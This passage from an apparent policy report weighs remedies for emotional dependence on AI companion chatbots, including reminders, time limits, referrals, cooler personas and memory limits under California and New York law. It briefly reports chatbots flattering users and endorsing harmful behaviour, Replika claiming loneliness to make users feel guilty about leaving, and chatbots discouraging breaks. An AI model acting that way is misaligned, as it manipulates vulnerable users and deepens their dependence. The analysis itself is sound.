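The laboratory experiments on AI labels give only indirect evidence about reminders. They suggest that a label can weaken a connection without preventing it, but they compared people who knew about the AI with people who didn't. A reminder repeats what a user may have known for months. None of the experiments measured emotional dependence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo were still asking researchers to study how reminders affect dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026).

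A trial could test whether reminders work through their content or simply by interrupting the conversation. One group would use a companion without interruptions, a second would get regular reminders that it is a machine, and a third would get neutral messages of the same length, such as how to save the conversation. If only the reminders reduced dependence, their content would matter. If both kinds of message reduced it equally, the interruption alone would be enough. If neither did, comfort or habit would explain dependence better than users forgetting that the chatbot is a machine.

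Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *d*)²

By this calculation, a study would need 1,568 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1, about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. To detect a difference of that size between the effects of reminders on isolated users and on other users, it would need about four times as many people, half of them isolated.

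### Limits and breaks

A time limit reduces how much someone uses a chatbot, but it reduces dependence only if heavy use causes dependence, and the link between the two doesn't establish that. Kirk's participants became attached to warm chatbots after using them for a few minutes each weekday, far below California's limit of two hours a day. The limit may protect a teenager's sleep and homework, which is a good reason to have one, but it still leaves enough time to become attached.

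Zhao's team tested a stricter measure, two weeks without AI, but on volunteers who hardly used it for company. A daily limit can cut off a teenager who didn't choose to stop, in the middle of a conversation. For someone already dependent, it may feel like a small outage every day. Users can also get round the limit by switching to another company's chatbot, because California counts only the time spent with one company's chatbots. Most of the companion users Yuan's team interviewed had used more than one.

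A prompt to take a break leaves the decision to the user, so it is gentler and easier to ignore. California's current rule combines the prompt with the reminder that the chatbot isn't human, so if teenagers logged off sooner after seeing both, nobody could tell which had worked. Adam's Law also requires measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. These measures may help more than a prompt, since a user who already wants to leave doesn't need to be told to take a break but could still be persuaded to stay.

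### Referral to other people

Telling isolated users to see more people can fail because, like one of Yuan's interviewees, they may have no one to turn to. Li and colleagues ran the closest test of a better referral. They reduced first-year students' loneliness by giving them someone to text instead of advising them to find someone. But they didn't test whether a chatbot could make the introduction, or whether people who already depended on a chatbot would accept it.

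Referring someone to a crisis line may save their life, but a helpline volunteer doesn't become a regular companion. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports won't include whether anyone called the line or was better off afterwards, so a rise could mean that referrals are reaching more people in need or that the software has become more sensitive.

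### A cooler chatbot

Of these remedies, making the chatbot less warm has the best experimental support. In Kirk's trial, people became less attached to colder versions of the chatbot, and their wellbeing after a month was no worse. But these participants had a cold chatbot from the first day. When updates made Replika and ChatGPT less affectionate, people who were already attached to them grieved. The trial therefore doesn't show that it is safe to make a chatbot colder for existing users.

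When New York's ban takes effect on 1 January, some teenagers who have confided in a character for a year may find that it no longer remembers what they told it and no longer says it missed them. Companies could soften the change by explaining it in advance.

The ban also lets researchers compare New Yorkers just under 18 with those just over, or teenagers in New York with those in California, where the main restrictions begin six months later. Either comparison would come closer to testing cause and effect than a survey of users, if companies don't apply New York's rules everywhere.

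Both states also restrict flattery for minors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted such systems more. This is a good reason to restrict flattery, but the committee doesn't mention dependence in its summary of the study, and Kirk's trial can't separate the effects of flattery and warmth.

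### What companies have promised

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supports Adam's Law and has said the law combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools. The company had earlier worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. A company's willingness to accept time limits and reminders is welcome, but it doesn't show that these measures work.

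Adam's Law may produce some evidence. Independent auditors must document how a company tested whether its protections for children were effective, and the company must publish a summary. But the first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most specialist companion apps until then, and their users are the most likely to be attached to a chatbot.

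### The cost to users

Chatbots could drop some cues with little loss, such as Replika's claims to be lonely, which made some users feel guilty about leaving. A paraphrase or an accurate memory is more useful, because it spares someone from explaining a bereavement again every evening. New York bans both claims of loneliness and memory for minors. Memory also made little difference to attachment in Kirk's trial, so the case for banning claims of loneliness is much stronger.

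Making chatbots less warm would probably reduce users' comfort more than their candour. Kirk's participants were almost as willing to confide in a cold chatbot as in a warm one, but De Freitas's caring companion relieved loneliness more than a plain assistant did. The relief seems to be short-lived. Unlike people with friends, though, isolated people may not be able to find it elsewhere, and for them an hour of relief may be worth some risk of attachment.

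Monitoring could do more damage to candour. To detect distress, as China requires, a platform has to analyse what people write. A user who chose a chatbot because nobody would judge or report them may stop mentioning the thoughts the system is meant to detect.

Restricting a chatbot's memory can also remove a protection. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Wednesday asks how to give away her cat. A listener who remembered Monday's conversation would be alarmed. New York's law bars the chatbot from using what she said about her mental health in earlier sessions, and its text contains no exception for safety. California's law has such an exception, because its definition of conversational memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.
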